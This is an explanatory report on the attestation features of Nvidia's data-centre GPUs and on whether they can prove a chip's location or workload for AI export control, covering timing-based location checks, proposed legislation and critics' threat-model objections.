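# Whether the trusted execution environments in data-centre GPUs can attest where a chip is or how it is used

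## What a data-centre GPU can already prove about itself

Data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips on which companies train and run large AI models. Beginning with the H100, Nvidia has built a trusted execution environment (TEE) into these chips, a hardware-protected mode that keeps other software on the machine from reading or altering the code and data inside. The GPU can also sign a statement about its identity and firmware, called an attestation. A remote customer can check the signature before sending any secrets.

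Nvidia built GPU attestation for customers who rent computers they never see. Export-control officials have taken an interest in it because, once a GPU has left the country, its seller and the government that licensed the sale may have little beyond the buyer's word for where it is and what it is doing. A statement signed by the chip would be better evidence. At present, the chip can attest to its identity, its firmware and some of its settings, but not to its location or workload.

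The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Some Chinese companies also rent time on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, so a chip can stay where its export licence allows and still be used for work that the controls are meant to prevent. One bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make chipmakers track where their advanced processors are, and another, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting.

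### From a fused key to a signed report

Running work inside a TEE is called confidential computing. Nvidia's *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing* compares the TEE to a locked box that should keep out the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), the host operating system, the company that owns the infrastructure, and anyone with physical access to the servers.

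The trusted execution environment on an H100 has to be switched on. Nvidia describes three settings: off, on, and a developers' setting that imitates the "on" workflow with the protections disabled. The command to change the setting comes from the host machine and takes effect when the GPU resets, so whoever runs the server makes the choice.

Everything the GPU signs depends on a private key, called the device key, which Nvidia burns into the chip's fuses during manufacture. Each chip gets a different key, and Nvidia keeps the matching public key so that it can issue a certificate for the device. Only the private key can make signatures, which anyone with the public key can check. The device key and the circuits that guard it form the chip's root of trust, the part a verifier has to assume is sound because nothing beneath it can check it. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow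 You Down* states that in the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's, the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system.

Nvidia publishes only overviews of what happens next. Much of the public detail comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the process by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100 and matching it against Nvidia's patents. Some points remain unclear. For example, one security processor on the chip does the attestation work according to an Nvidia talk, but a different one does it according to the patents. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, since both processors sit inside the trusted boundary. That reasoning is adequate for a cloud customer who already trusts Nvidia, but a foreign regulator might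 be less satisfied with a system whose decisive parts outsiders have to infer.

When the GPU powers on, a process called secure boot starts with a program in read-only memory that nobody can change after manufacture. This program checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before letting it run. That firmware can then check what follows, and so on through several small processors inside the chip. An owner can write altered firmware to the board, but the GPU should not run it.

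The GPU also keeps a record of what it started. For each important piece of firmware and configuration, it computes a cryptographic hash, called a measurement, which is a short string that changes if even one bit of the input changes. Measurements let a remote party tell which version of the firmware is running, which secure boot alone cannot do. This matters because Nvidia has signed many versions over the years, and an old one with a known vulnerability may still carry a valid signature.

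The GPU signs reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Different firmware should therefore produce a different attestation key, which the old certificate would not cover.

A verifier must also be able to tell that the device key belongs to an Nvidia GPU and not to somebody's laptop. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that without a certificate chain, a verifier knows only that some key signed a hash. Nvidia's chain has five certificates. The first is the company's root certificate, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the authority that provisions the chips, the individual device and the device's attestation key. The verification software uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, because a tampered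 driver could supply a false one, and checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

### The CPU's half of the arrangement

To do confidential computing, a GPU needs a central processor with its own TEE, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. These protect a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor and the host operating system never have. The customer's program and the Nvidia driver that controls the GPU both run inside this virtual machine.

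The PCIe link between the CPU and the GPU is an ordinary connection on the circuit board, and an owner with the right equipment can tap it. The driver and the GPU therefore begin with a cryptographic handshake that gives them a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100. Data leaves the virtual machine encrypted and goes into a staging area that both sides can reach. The GPU fetches it from there and decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory. On Blackwell systems with several GPUs, encryption also covers NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

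Gu and colleagues tested how well the GPU shuts out the host by trying to read every control register that the host can address, about 4.2 million reads in all. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. With it on, the share fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, and Nvidia has not published what most of these do. They also found that some of the bookkeeping around commands to the GPU crosses the link unencrypted, so a hostile host could follow the commands and perhaps reorder or repeat them. These are real weaknesses for a customer with secrets to protect, but they matter less to an outside verifier because neither exposes the device key.

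The dependence on the CPU matters more. The confidential virtual machine has full authority to configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into it also undermines the GPU's protection, and researchers have published many flaws in both AMD's and Intel's versions. A careful verifier therefore asks for signed statements from both the CPU and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this pairing on current hardware, where Intel's processor signs a measurement of the software in the virtual machine, the GPU signs its own report, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain passes verification. Intel documents a similar arrangement with two independent verifiers, its own Trust Authority service and Nvidia's.

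Leaving confidential mode on slows a GPU only slightly. On a Blackwell server running one large open-weight language model, Nvidia measured a throughput loss of 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load. A regulator could therefore require exported chips to run in this mode all the time without much loss of speed, though the owner would also need a suitable CPU and software.

### One attestation exchange

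Suppose a verifier in Washington wants to check an H100 in a data centre in Malaysia. A developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, sets out the usual sequence for such a check, and the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues describes the rest.

1. The verifier generates a random number that it has never used before, known as a nonce, and sends it to software inside the confidential virtual machine.
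2. That software passes the nonce to the Nvidia driver, which asks the GPU for signed measurements.
3. The GPU puts the nonce and its measurements into a report, signs the report with its attestation key and hands it back. The verifier receives it along with the certificate chain.
4. The verifier follows the chain up to Nvidia's root certificate and checks for revocations.
5. It uses the public key in the attestation certificate to check the signature on the report, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
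6. It reads off the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS (the GPU's basic start-up firmware), fetches Nvidia's reference values for those versions, and compares the measurements with them.

Nvidia publishes the reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests, each listing the hashes that a given driver or VBIOS version should produce. If any measurement does not match a permitted value, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

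The nonce lets a verifier detect replayed reports. An owner could save a valid report from January and send it again in June, after the chip had changed hands, but it would contain the old nonce. A matching nonce shows that the GPU made its report after the verifier sent the challenge, but not how long after or where. A reply routed to Washington through three countries verifies just as well as one from the next room, so anyone who wants to learn about distance has to time the exchange as well.

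Most users leave the checking to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which Nvidia released in July 2023 with support for the H100. According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, writing for Intel and Nvidia, the service takes in a GPU's report, fetches the reference values, checks the signatures and certificates, and returns its findings as a signed token that a third party can verify. A customer whose machines have no internet connection can run the check locally, but the local data about revoked certificates may be out of date.

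Using attestation for export control would put Nvidia in an unusual position, because the company makes the key, writes the firmware, publishes the values that count as correct and usually checks the result. A government could check the result with its own verifier, but it would still depend on Nvidia for the rest.

Nvidia says the attestation exchange typically happens once, at start-up, before the customer releases a decryption key or other secret into the virtual machine. That suits a customer who wants to know whether it is safe to begin. A regulator would have to repeat the exchange, with a new nonce each time, and would need some rule for chips that stop responding.

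### What the signed result contains

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every field in an attestation result. The newest version has six fields for the check as a whole and 31 for each GPU. Many of them record whether an intermediate step succeeded, such as whether the verifier could fetch a reference file, and only a few carry information about the chip.

| Field or group of fields | What a verifier learns from it |
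|---|---|
| Nonce and nonce match | The GPU made the report after this particular challenge |
| Hardware model and unique identifier | Which kind of GPU answered, and which individual chip |
| Certificate status | Nvidia issued the chip's identity and has not revoked it |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | Which releases of Nvidia's software are in use |
| Measurement result | Whether the measured state agrees with Nvidia's reference values |
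| Secure boot and debug status | Whether signature checks at start-up are on, and whether debugging facilities are open |
| Switch connections (optional) | How the GPU connects to the switches that join it to other GPUs |

Attestation can already help find diverted chips. If a seller records which customer bought each chip, an attestation under one customer's account from a chip sold to another is a good reason to investigate. The chip's unique identifier is much harder to fake than a serial number on a sticker, provided that the device key has stayed secret.

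But the list has no field for country, coordinates or network address, and none for hours of operation, number of calculations or model name. The signature covers only what the chip puts into its report, and the chip cannot sense its location.

Nvidia does get some information about location from IP addresses, which often reveal the country a connection comes from. According to the privacy notice for its attestation service, Nvidia collects these addresses together with each GPU's unique identity. But the IP address is not part of the signed report, and an owner elsewhere can appear to be in Singapore by forwarding traffic through a rented server there.

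Attestation can show slightly more about workload, because the CPU's signed statement includes a hash of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. A verifier who knows that software thoroughly, and knows that it can only serve answers from one particular model, can infer a good deal from the hash about what the machine is for. But most virtual machines start a general-purpose operating system, and the hash doesn't show what the user runs after that. The verifier can't use the GPU's ordinary performance counters either. Nvidia disables all of them in confidential mode, the setting that makes the chip's statements most trustworthy, because an attacker could use the counters to work out what a customer is computing.

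### Location attestation and usage attestation

Regulators would like to add two kinds of evidence to the list, each tied to a particular chip. Location attestation bounds where the chip is, and usage attestation is evidence of how much or what kind of work it has done. Either can exist without the other. For example, proof that a chip is in Japan does not show what it is being used to train.

"Bounds" is the important word in the first definition. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats location verification as a special kind of remote attestation and distinguishes finding a chip that could be anywhere from establishing that it is not in a restricted country. Anti-smuggling work requires only the second, and a very rough bound can be enough for that even if it is nearly useless for finding the chip. Nvidia has begun to ask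 some customers for this kind of evidence. On 30 November 2026, it said that some overseas cloud providers would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify the identity and location of their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Usage attestation covers a wider range of claims than location attestation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes claims about the amount of computation in a training run, the data used and the training techniques. A government might care about the amount of computation because a rule can depend on it. For example, the reporting rule in the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 applied to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could learn how many operations a developer had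 used only from the developer.

Public argument often confuses both ideas with remote shutdown. Switching a chip off remotely would need a separate mechanism from proving its location. O'Gara and colleagues describe one called offline licensing, in which the chip meters its work, accepts signed licences for a fixed amount of it, and slows down or stops when the licence runs out. The Chip Security Act does not ask for this. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause that bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a geofence. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, wants to go further. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), he plans to propose a separate law next year that would require advanced processors to verify an operating licence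 before they connect. A regulator could combine the two and disable any chip that failed a location check, but that would be a further step for a legislature to accept or reject.

A GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals and reports the result. The signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and IAPS estimates that faking them can cost as little as $200. Having the GPU sign the coordinates would not help much, because the signature would prove only that the chip had received them, not that they were true. In the more promising proposals, the verifier takes the measurement, and the chip's signature shows which chip answered.

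They also need the owner's cooperation. IAPS stresses that its proposal would let owners make claims that others can check, and would not permit unilateral monitoring. The challenge reaches the chip through the owner's network, and the owner can always disconnect the chip. A regulator would then have to work out why the chip didn't respond, and IAPS counts a chip that stops reporting among the signs that warrant an investigation.

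### How hard the owner will try to cheat

The value of an attestation depends on who might want to falsify it. In a rented data centre, the TEE protects the tenant from the owner. In export control, the regulator relies on the attestation, and the suspect is the owner, who may also be the only user. Owners vary widely in how much they would spend on deception and how much they would mind being caught.

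*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, sorts them into three settings. It was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. O'Gara and colleagues use the same scheme. "Adversary" here means anyone who tries to get round the mechanism, including an otherwise respectable company dodging a rule.

In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to being caught. A large cloud company that depends on its good standing with regulators is an example. It might let records lapse or report a transfer late, but it is very unlikely to set up a laboratory to extract keys from chips, and the risk of an embarrassing mismatch may be enough to keep it honest.

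Covertly adversarial owners will spend substantial sums but want to avoid being caught. One example is a reseller who moves chips across a border while pretending they never left. Against such owners, a mechanism need not be unbreakable if breaking it leaves marks. CNAS suggests that tamper-evident chips could be good enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

An openly adversarial owner has very large resources and does not care who finds out. The clearest example would be a government holding chips that no inspector can reach. Detection would not deter such an owner, so the hardware has to withstand attack unaided. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these technologies do not typically have defences against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The threat model that Gu and colleagues set out for Nvidia's system explicitly excludes one such attack, opening the chip's package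 to probe the connections inside.

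## The view that existing chips can attest their location now

The main supporters of location checks concede that a determined government could probably defeat them, but they have smugglers in mind. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, describes the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. The shipment may be a handful of GPUs or 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

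This takes little deception after the first sale, because nobody checks on the chips again. In *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Mulligan (2025) quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes American export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export. Supporters think a software update to chips already in use could do much to fix this.

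### The argument from existing hardware

In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. The chip holds a signing key that its owner cannot read.
2. The chip can use the key to sign a challenge it has never received before.
3. The time the signed reply takes to come back sets a maximum distance between the chip and the sender of the challenge.
4. Export control needs only country-level precision.
5. Software can therefore do the job, without new silicon.

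Supporters rely on Nvidia's own documents for the claim that the key is secret. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, tells Mulligan that, according to those documents, the key is very small and hard to remove because it sits on the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Removing it would take highly specialised tools, though Mulligan accepts that somebody might try, given the stakes. A distributor who relabels boxes is unlikely to own such tools, but a state laboratory might.

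The claim about signing is the best established of the five, because cloud customers already rely on it whenever they request an attestation. A location check would use the same exchange, with a trusted server sending the challenge and timing the reply.

Timing works because no signal travels faster than light, and signals in optical fibre travel at only about two thirds of that speed. An owner can delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look further away. The owner cannot send a valid reply before the challenge arrives, because the reply has to include the new nonce. A private fibre line can be faster than the ordinary internet and so make a chip look somewhat closer than a verifier would expect, but the speed of light still limits this effect.

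Tim Fist, a former engineer who co-wrote the CNAS paper *Secure, Governable Chips*, expects timing to show which country a chip is in, according to TechSpot. That would usually be enough to show that GPUs sold to Malaysia had not gone to China. Locating chips near borders is harder. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a rough estimate could easily cover both.

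Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told Mulligan that he doesn't think the software update "would be that much work" for Nvidia. The communication hardware is already there, so the company would only have to let the chip and the trusted servers exchange messages.

The timetable depends heavily on whether he is right. The Chip Security Act would allow 180 days after enactment, and some critics object that major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. That objection applies only if the chips need a new architecture. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a software rollout could take as little as six months.

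Even if all five points hold, a verifier learns only that something holding the chip's key was within a certain distance of a server at a certain moment. To conclude that the GPU itself was there, the verifier also has to assume that the key exists nowhere else and that nobody can use it remotely.

### Brass and Aarne's two problems

Two papers from 2024 set out the proposal. In the CNAS paper, Onni Aarne and co-authors argue that leading chips already have many of the functions needed for what they call on-chip governance, and that these functions could be used for location verification as well as operating licences. Aarne also wrote the IAPS report *Location Verification for AI Chips* with a colleague, Brass, and most later versions of the argument build on that report.

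Brass and Aarne treat finding a chip and showing that it is not in a restricted country as separate problems. They call the first, in which the chip could be anywhere, the General Geolocation Problem. A good solution would let regulators trace stolen chips, or notice when thousands of GPUs were gathered in one place, which might mean that somebody was preparing to train a large AI model. But spotting a cluster would take a precision of a few kilometres, and an owner could shift the estimated location by delaying the replies to some servers more than others. Brass and Aarne leave several issues with the general problem unresolved.

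Ruling out a restricted country, which they call the Anti-Smuggling Geolocation Problem, is much easier, because one fast reply can be enough. In their example, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest trusted server is in Osaka. If the company installs the chip in Tokyo, the reply is fast enough to make a location in China implausible. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the reply takes several times as long, which is too slow to rule out China.

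The slow reply does not prove that the chip is in China, since a congested line in Tokyo could also cause one. Brass and Aarne propose a hard time limit, so that only a fast reply counts as evidence that a chip is outside China. This greatly weakens the most obvious way to cheat, which is to delay the replies. Delay may help someone hide a chip from a general search, but it does not help them show that a chip is outside China.

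They conclude that a purely software-based scheme of this kind seems feasible and fairly cheap in the near future, and is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. Each chip would need its own secret key in protected storage, a narrow interface for answering challenges, and a program to communicate with the servers. They suggest that the H100's trusted execution environment could likely handle the chip's part after a firmware update. The chip would not need a trustworthy clock, since the server can do all the timing.

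The word "likely" is important because Brass and Aarne only sketch the cryptographic half of the design. They leave open what kind of keys to use, where the keys should be, and whether the server must prove its identity to the chip as well as the reverse. They name chipmakers and BIS as candidates to run the checks but don't settle on either. These are large omissions, because the measurements are useless unless the right chip is answering. Their finding supports the claim that timing can help detect smuggling more strongly than the claim that an H100 can take part securely.

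### A check from sale to inspection

A later implementation outline from IAPS, informed by interviews with seven professors, adds much of the procedural detail. Suppose a company in Malaysia has bought a thousand GPUs under an American export licence.

At registration, the seller records each chip's identifier, its buyer and the buyer's stated location for it in a registry. The registry is optional in the IAPS design, but without it a verifier could not tell that a chip had moved from one permitted buyer to another. Brass and Aarne compare location checks to the registers that mobile networks use to refuse stolen phones, which work because every phone has a unique number. The buyer also has to let the checks through its firewall, since most data centres block unexpected incoming traffic.

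The trusted servers, called landmarks, are in known locations. The machine that houses the GPU opens an encrypted connection to one landmark, which passes the machine's address to others within range of the declared location. Each of those landmarks then sends its own challenge.

Most GPUs cannot communicate over a network themselves, so the CPU does it for them. IAPS says the CPU must only relay messages that the GPU has signed, and must never be able to copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely. Otherwise, a CPU in Kuala Lumpur could answer promptly on behalf of a GPU in Shenzhen. Newer products that place the CPU and GPU together make this harder by limiting the distance between them.

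Each landmark measures the round-trip time repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest result because congestion has affected it least. It converts that time into a maximum distance, using a scale that the landmarks have worked out by timing one another. The landmarks then combine their estimates using a method that should still work if an attacker controls a few of them.

The chip passes if the area where it could be lies wholly inside permitted territory. If not, the system repeats the check over hours or days and flags the chip only if the suspicious readings persist. Before a formal investigation, analysts can trace the route the messages took, compare it with databases of internet addresses, or ask the internet provider about its network. A legislature could add an automatic penalty, such as slowing the chip down, but IAPS would wait until thorough testing had shown the system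 to be accurate and secure.

The remaining chips need an inspection visit. Some will be in the right place but have a bad connection, and others will have stopped responding because their owner sold them, scrapped them or put them in storage. IAPS would require owners to report resales and decommissioning so that officials could tell such cases from diversion. An inspector can then go to the declared address and look for the serial numbers.

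Repeated checks also build up a history of response times. If a GPU's response time to a landmark has always been about the same and suddenly changes, the owner may have moved the GPU. A new network connection could have the same effect, so the change is only a reason to ask the owner.

Fairly little data leaves the building. Burga told Mulligan that the check would reveal nothing about what the customer is doing with the chip, "not even where exactly the chip is". This is true of the timing itself, but supporters tend to also recommend a registry of the owner and declared address of every advanced GPU, which would hold much more information.

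### The cost

Brass and Aarne estimate that the scheme would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They expect that several dozen landmark servers at most would cover the world for anti-smuggling purposes. They estimate that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, but call these per-server figures extremely tentative.

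On those figures, 40 landmarks would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years. The upper figure would leave almost none of the headline estimate for the engineers who write the firmware or the officials who follow up the results, so the estimate is best read as the cost of the landmark network.

According to Transformer, IAPS has since raised its estimate considerably and now expects the scheme to need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Renting space on existing cloud services could reduce this. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the trade the scheme is meant to disrupt, since a Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. The original estimate may be too low by a factor of ten or more, but that would not weaken the case for the scheme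 much.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has compared the costs and benefits of checking location by network timing and by physical inspection. CSET found timing more cost-effective, and concluded that the best system would probably combine it with a small number of inspections.

### Support in Congress, and Nvidia's replies

Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who later co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, brought the idea to Congress in the spring of 2025. Foster, who has designed chips, argued that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology. TechSpot reports that independent experts Reuters consulted agreed. Fist, who explained the timing method in the same coverage, had helped write the CNAS proposal a year earlier, so his support was not a new, independent assessment.

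Reuters also reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips and others across its data centres for security. This shows that a large operator finds such tracking practical. It is little evidence of whether the tracking would resist cheating, because Google has no reason to deceive itself about where its chips are.

A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 comes closer to the proposal. Transformer reports that the method has been tried successfully on H100s for AI security purposes, using servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service. CAIS Action Fund likewise cites working prototypes on the H100. Transformer does not identify who ran the trial, gives no delays, distances or number of chips, and mentions no attempt to fool the system. The trial therefore supports the claim that an existing H100 and ordinary rented servers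 can carry out the exchange, but it gives no evidence that the exchange would withstand a dishonest owner.

Accounts of Nvidia's own position differ. Mulligan reports that by May 2025 the company had acknowledged that it would be technically feasible to develop a system sending "limited telemetry", including information on location. But Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor in which former congressional staffers recall Nvidia telling them that year that the bill's location requirement could not be met. Nvidia reportedly said it would take entirely new technology and would still be easy to spoof.

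Foster gave the opposite account in an interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, saying that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could carry out the measures in the bill. He described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Foster did not ask why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

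Foster wants the bill to pass, and his account relies on his memory of a conversation. The staffers' account is also a recollection, and it is third-hand. The two may conflict less than they seem to, because the bill as drafted would accept facility inspections or company attestations as well as signals from the chip. An engineer could truthfully say that Nvidia was able to comply while a lobbyist warned that the signals were easy to fake.

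Nvidia's own software is better evidence than either recollection. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, by December 2025 Nvidia had privately demonstrated optional software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that uses the GPU's confidential computing features and time delay to indicate the country where a chip is running. This makes it hard to argue that the basic method needs technology nobody has. But Nvidia designed the tool for customers who want to monitor their own chips and so have no motive to defeat it. The staffers' other recollection, that Nvidia thought tracking would be easy to spoof, could still be right.

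### What supporters expect from it

Brass and Aarne do not think timing will reliably locate every chip whose owner is willing to spend money on deception. They list private fibre lines and hacked landmarks among the ways to get around it. They compare timing to an email spam filter, which people still use even though it stops the lazy attempts and misses some of the clever ones.

A covert smuggler is harder to deter than a large company that fears embarrassment. Brass and Aarne argue that the smuggler would have to keep every chip's apparent location plausible at all times, and that a single mistake could expose the operation. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, similarly argues that the operator of a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. It grants that software checks are easier to spoof than tamper-proof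 mechanisms designed into the hardware, but it would start with software because the tamper-proof mechanisms would likely need significant further research.

This argument from scale is persuasive if an operator has to fake each chip's location separately, but weaker if one trick, such as a fast private line into a permitted country, works for the whole building.

Brass and Aarne claim only that, against a government that does not mind being caught, the checks would raise costs and sometimes expose the people who supplied the chips. A state laboratory could disconnect its GPUs and never answer a challenge. The verifier would still have the name of the company that bought them and the date they stopped responding, which might be enough to stop that company from buying more.

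The immediate benefit is that inspectors have fewer chips to investigate. An expert quoted by Reuters in 2025 described the result as two groups of chips, those "very likely to not have been smuggled and ones that warrant further investigation". If 950 of the thousand GPUs in Malaysia pass, an official knows which 50 serial numbers to ask about. At the moment, the official would have to treat all thousand alike or pick some at random.

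Even perfect checks would leave some ways round the export controls. IAPS names two of them, renting AI chips in permitted countries and using domestically made chips. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats where chips are, who uses them and what for as three separate things to verify. BIS would also need staff to act on the results, and Mulligan describes the agency as sorely underfunded. Unless Congress pays for more staff, BIS may struggle to follow up on the chips that a location check flags.

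## The view that these environments were built against a different attacker

A location check is useful only if a smuggled chip cannot easily pass it. Critics doubt that today's GPUs can guarantee this, because Nvidia built the GPUs' trusted execution environments for confidential computing, which protects a tenant's data from other software on the machine and from the cloud company that runs it. Location and usage attestation have to protect a verifier from the chip's owner, who may have physical access to the chip for years with nobody watching.

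Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, describe the danger of a decoy. If an owner could copy the device key out of a GPU, a small computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer the landmarks with a valid signature while the GPU ran in Shenzhen. The landmarks would accurately time replies from the wrong machine. Researchers have published physical extractions of secrets from other chips, though Tee and Happel cite none from an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Their objection concerns what Nvidia designed the hardware to withstand, and they do not report a break.

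### The tenant's attacker and the verifier's attacker

The company that houses a cloud server usually also runs its hypervisor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, explains that the design assumes this company's software may be hostile but relies on the company not to attack the silicon physically.

This is a reasonable assumption for a cloud customer, because a large cloud provider that took apart its own servers to steal a customer's data would risk its whole business. An owner hiding smuggled chips has much less reason to leave the hardware alone.

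| | Confidential computing for a tenant | Location or usage attestation for a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who is trusted | The GPU and CPU makers, and the host company not to attack the silicon | The GPU maker, and the CPU maker where the scheme relies on the CPU |
| Who attacks | Other tenants, a hostile hypervisor, the host company's software and staff | The owner, who may be a reseller, an AI company or a government |
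| What access the attacker has | Full control of the host's software, and perhaps taps on the connections between chips | All of that, plus unsupervised possession of the chip for its working life |
| What the attacker gains | The tenant's data, code or model | A false record of where the chip is or what it has done |
| What a disconnected chip means | An outage | Possibly a smuggled chip |

Researchers who build on these environments usually accept the tenant's threat model. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to properties of large AI models, assumes that the H100's hardware can be trusted and excludes physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another. Imamura's *Attestable Audit* (2026), which analyses a scheme for auditing secret software, also excludes physical attacks. These exclusions are sensible for the problems the researchers were addressing, but smuggling involves physically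 moving GPUs, so a regulator cannot adopt the same security arguments unchanged.

Even ordinary cloud customers have a version of this problem. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, point out that customers depend on a reputable provider for physical protection, yet an attestation does not identify the provider that has the machine. They suggest that cloud companies publish the unique identifiers of their Intel processors so that customers can check that theirs is on the list.

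A regulator could use such a list to tell a well-known cloud company's server from an unknown operator's. But Rezabek and colleagues accept that customers would still be trusting the provider to prevent physical attacks. The list is therefore of little help to a regulator that suspects the provider itself.

### What Nvidia places outside its protection

Tee and Happel base their objection on an Nvidia white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The white paper lists five kinds of attack that confidential mode is meant to resist: software attacks, basic physical attacks, software rollback, cryptographic attacks, and the rollback or replay of data. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service.

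Their example of a basic physical attack is an interposer, a device inserted into a connection such as PCIe or the memory bus to read the traffic. They do not define "sophisticated" or list the attacks that it covers. Nvidia seems to mean that it protects the connections between chips but makes no promise about attacks on the chip itself. Tee and Happel read the text this way, and Gu and colleagues drew a similar line when they excluded attacks that open the chip's package. Nvidia's marketing comparison with a locked box that keeps out anyone with physical access is therefore too broad.

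The protection may be narrower still on the CPU's side. Nvidia says it aims to defend against interposers on DDR memory, but that memory belongs to the CPU, and Nertney and Mandakolathur leave its encryption to the CPU makers. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's threat model excludes interposers on the memory bus. A server that pairs an AMD processor with an Nvidia GPU therefore seems to get only the weaker of the two assurances. AMD's current firmware begins to address part of this gap by checking for one published type of memory attack at start-up and including the result in the attestation.

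Excluding denial of service is reasonable for a tenant. Nertney and Mandakolathur give the examples of a host cutting off the network or disconnecting the GPU's power. The tenant loses the service, but the data stays confidential because the temporary encryption keys disappear when the GPU resets. In export control, however, disconnecting a chip is the easiest way to avoid a check, and the hardware offers no defence against it.

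Some of Nvidia's protections would hinder a dishonest owner as well as a dishonest host. In confidential mode, the GPU disables a common debugging connection and lets the server's remote-management processor read only anonymous information about the card's health. The owner controls this mode, so a regulator would have to require it and check that it was on.

### What a location check takes for granted

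A verifier can time a reply to work out the maximum distance to the signer. To conclude anything about the GPU, the verifier must make further assumptions about the key, the firmware, the certificates and sometimes the CPU.

If the device key is not secret, the location check fails completely, because the verifier cannot tell a decoy's signature from the GPU's. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that such checks will work only if owners cannot read the keys in their chips.

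Dishonest firmware is a greater threat to usage attestation than to location checks. Firmware cannot sign a nonce before it arrives, so the speed of light still limits how far away the signing chip can be. However, bad firmware might give the owner a certified signing key to use elsewhere, which would be as harmful as a copied device key. Usage attestation is more exposed because firmware that miscounts a chip's work can put a genuine signature on a false total.

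Secure boot should keep out firmware that Nvidia has not signed, but signed firmware can still have flaws, and outsiders have little chance to check it. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the only open-source component of the system is the driver's kernel module, which runs on the CPU.

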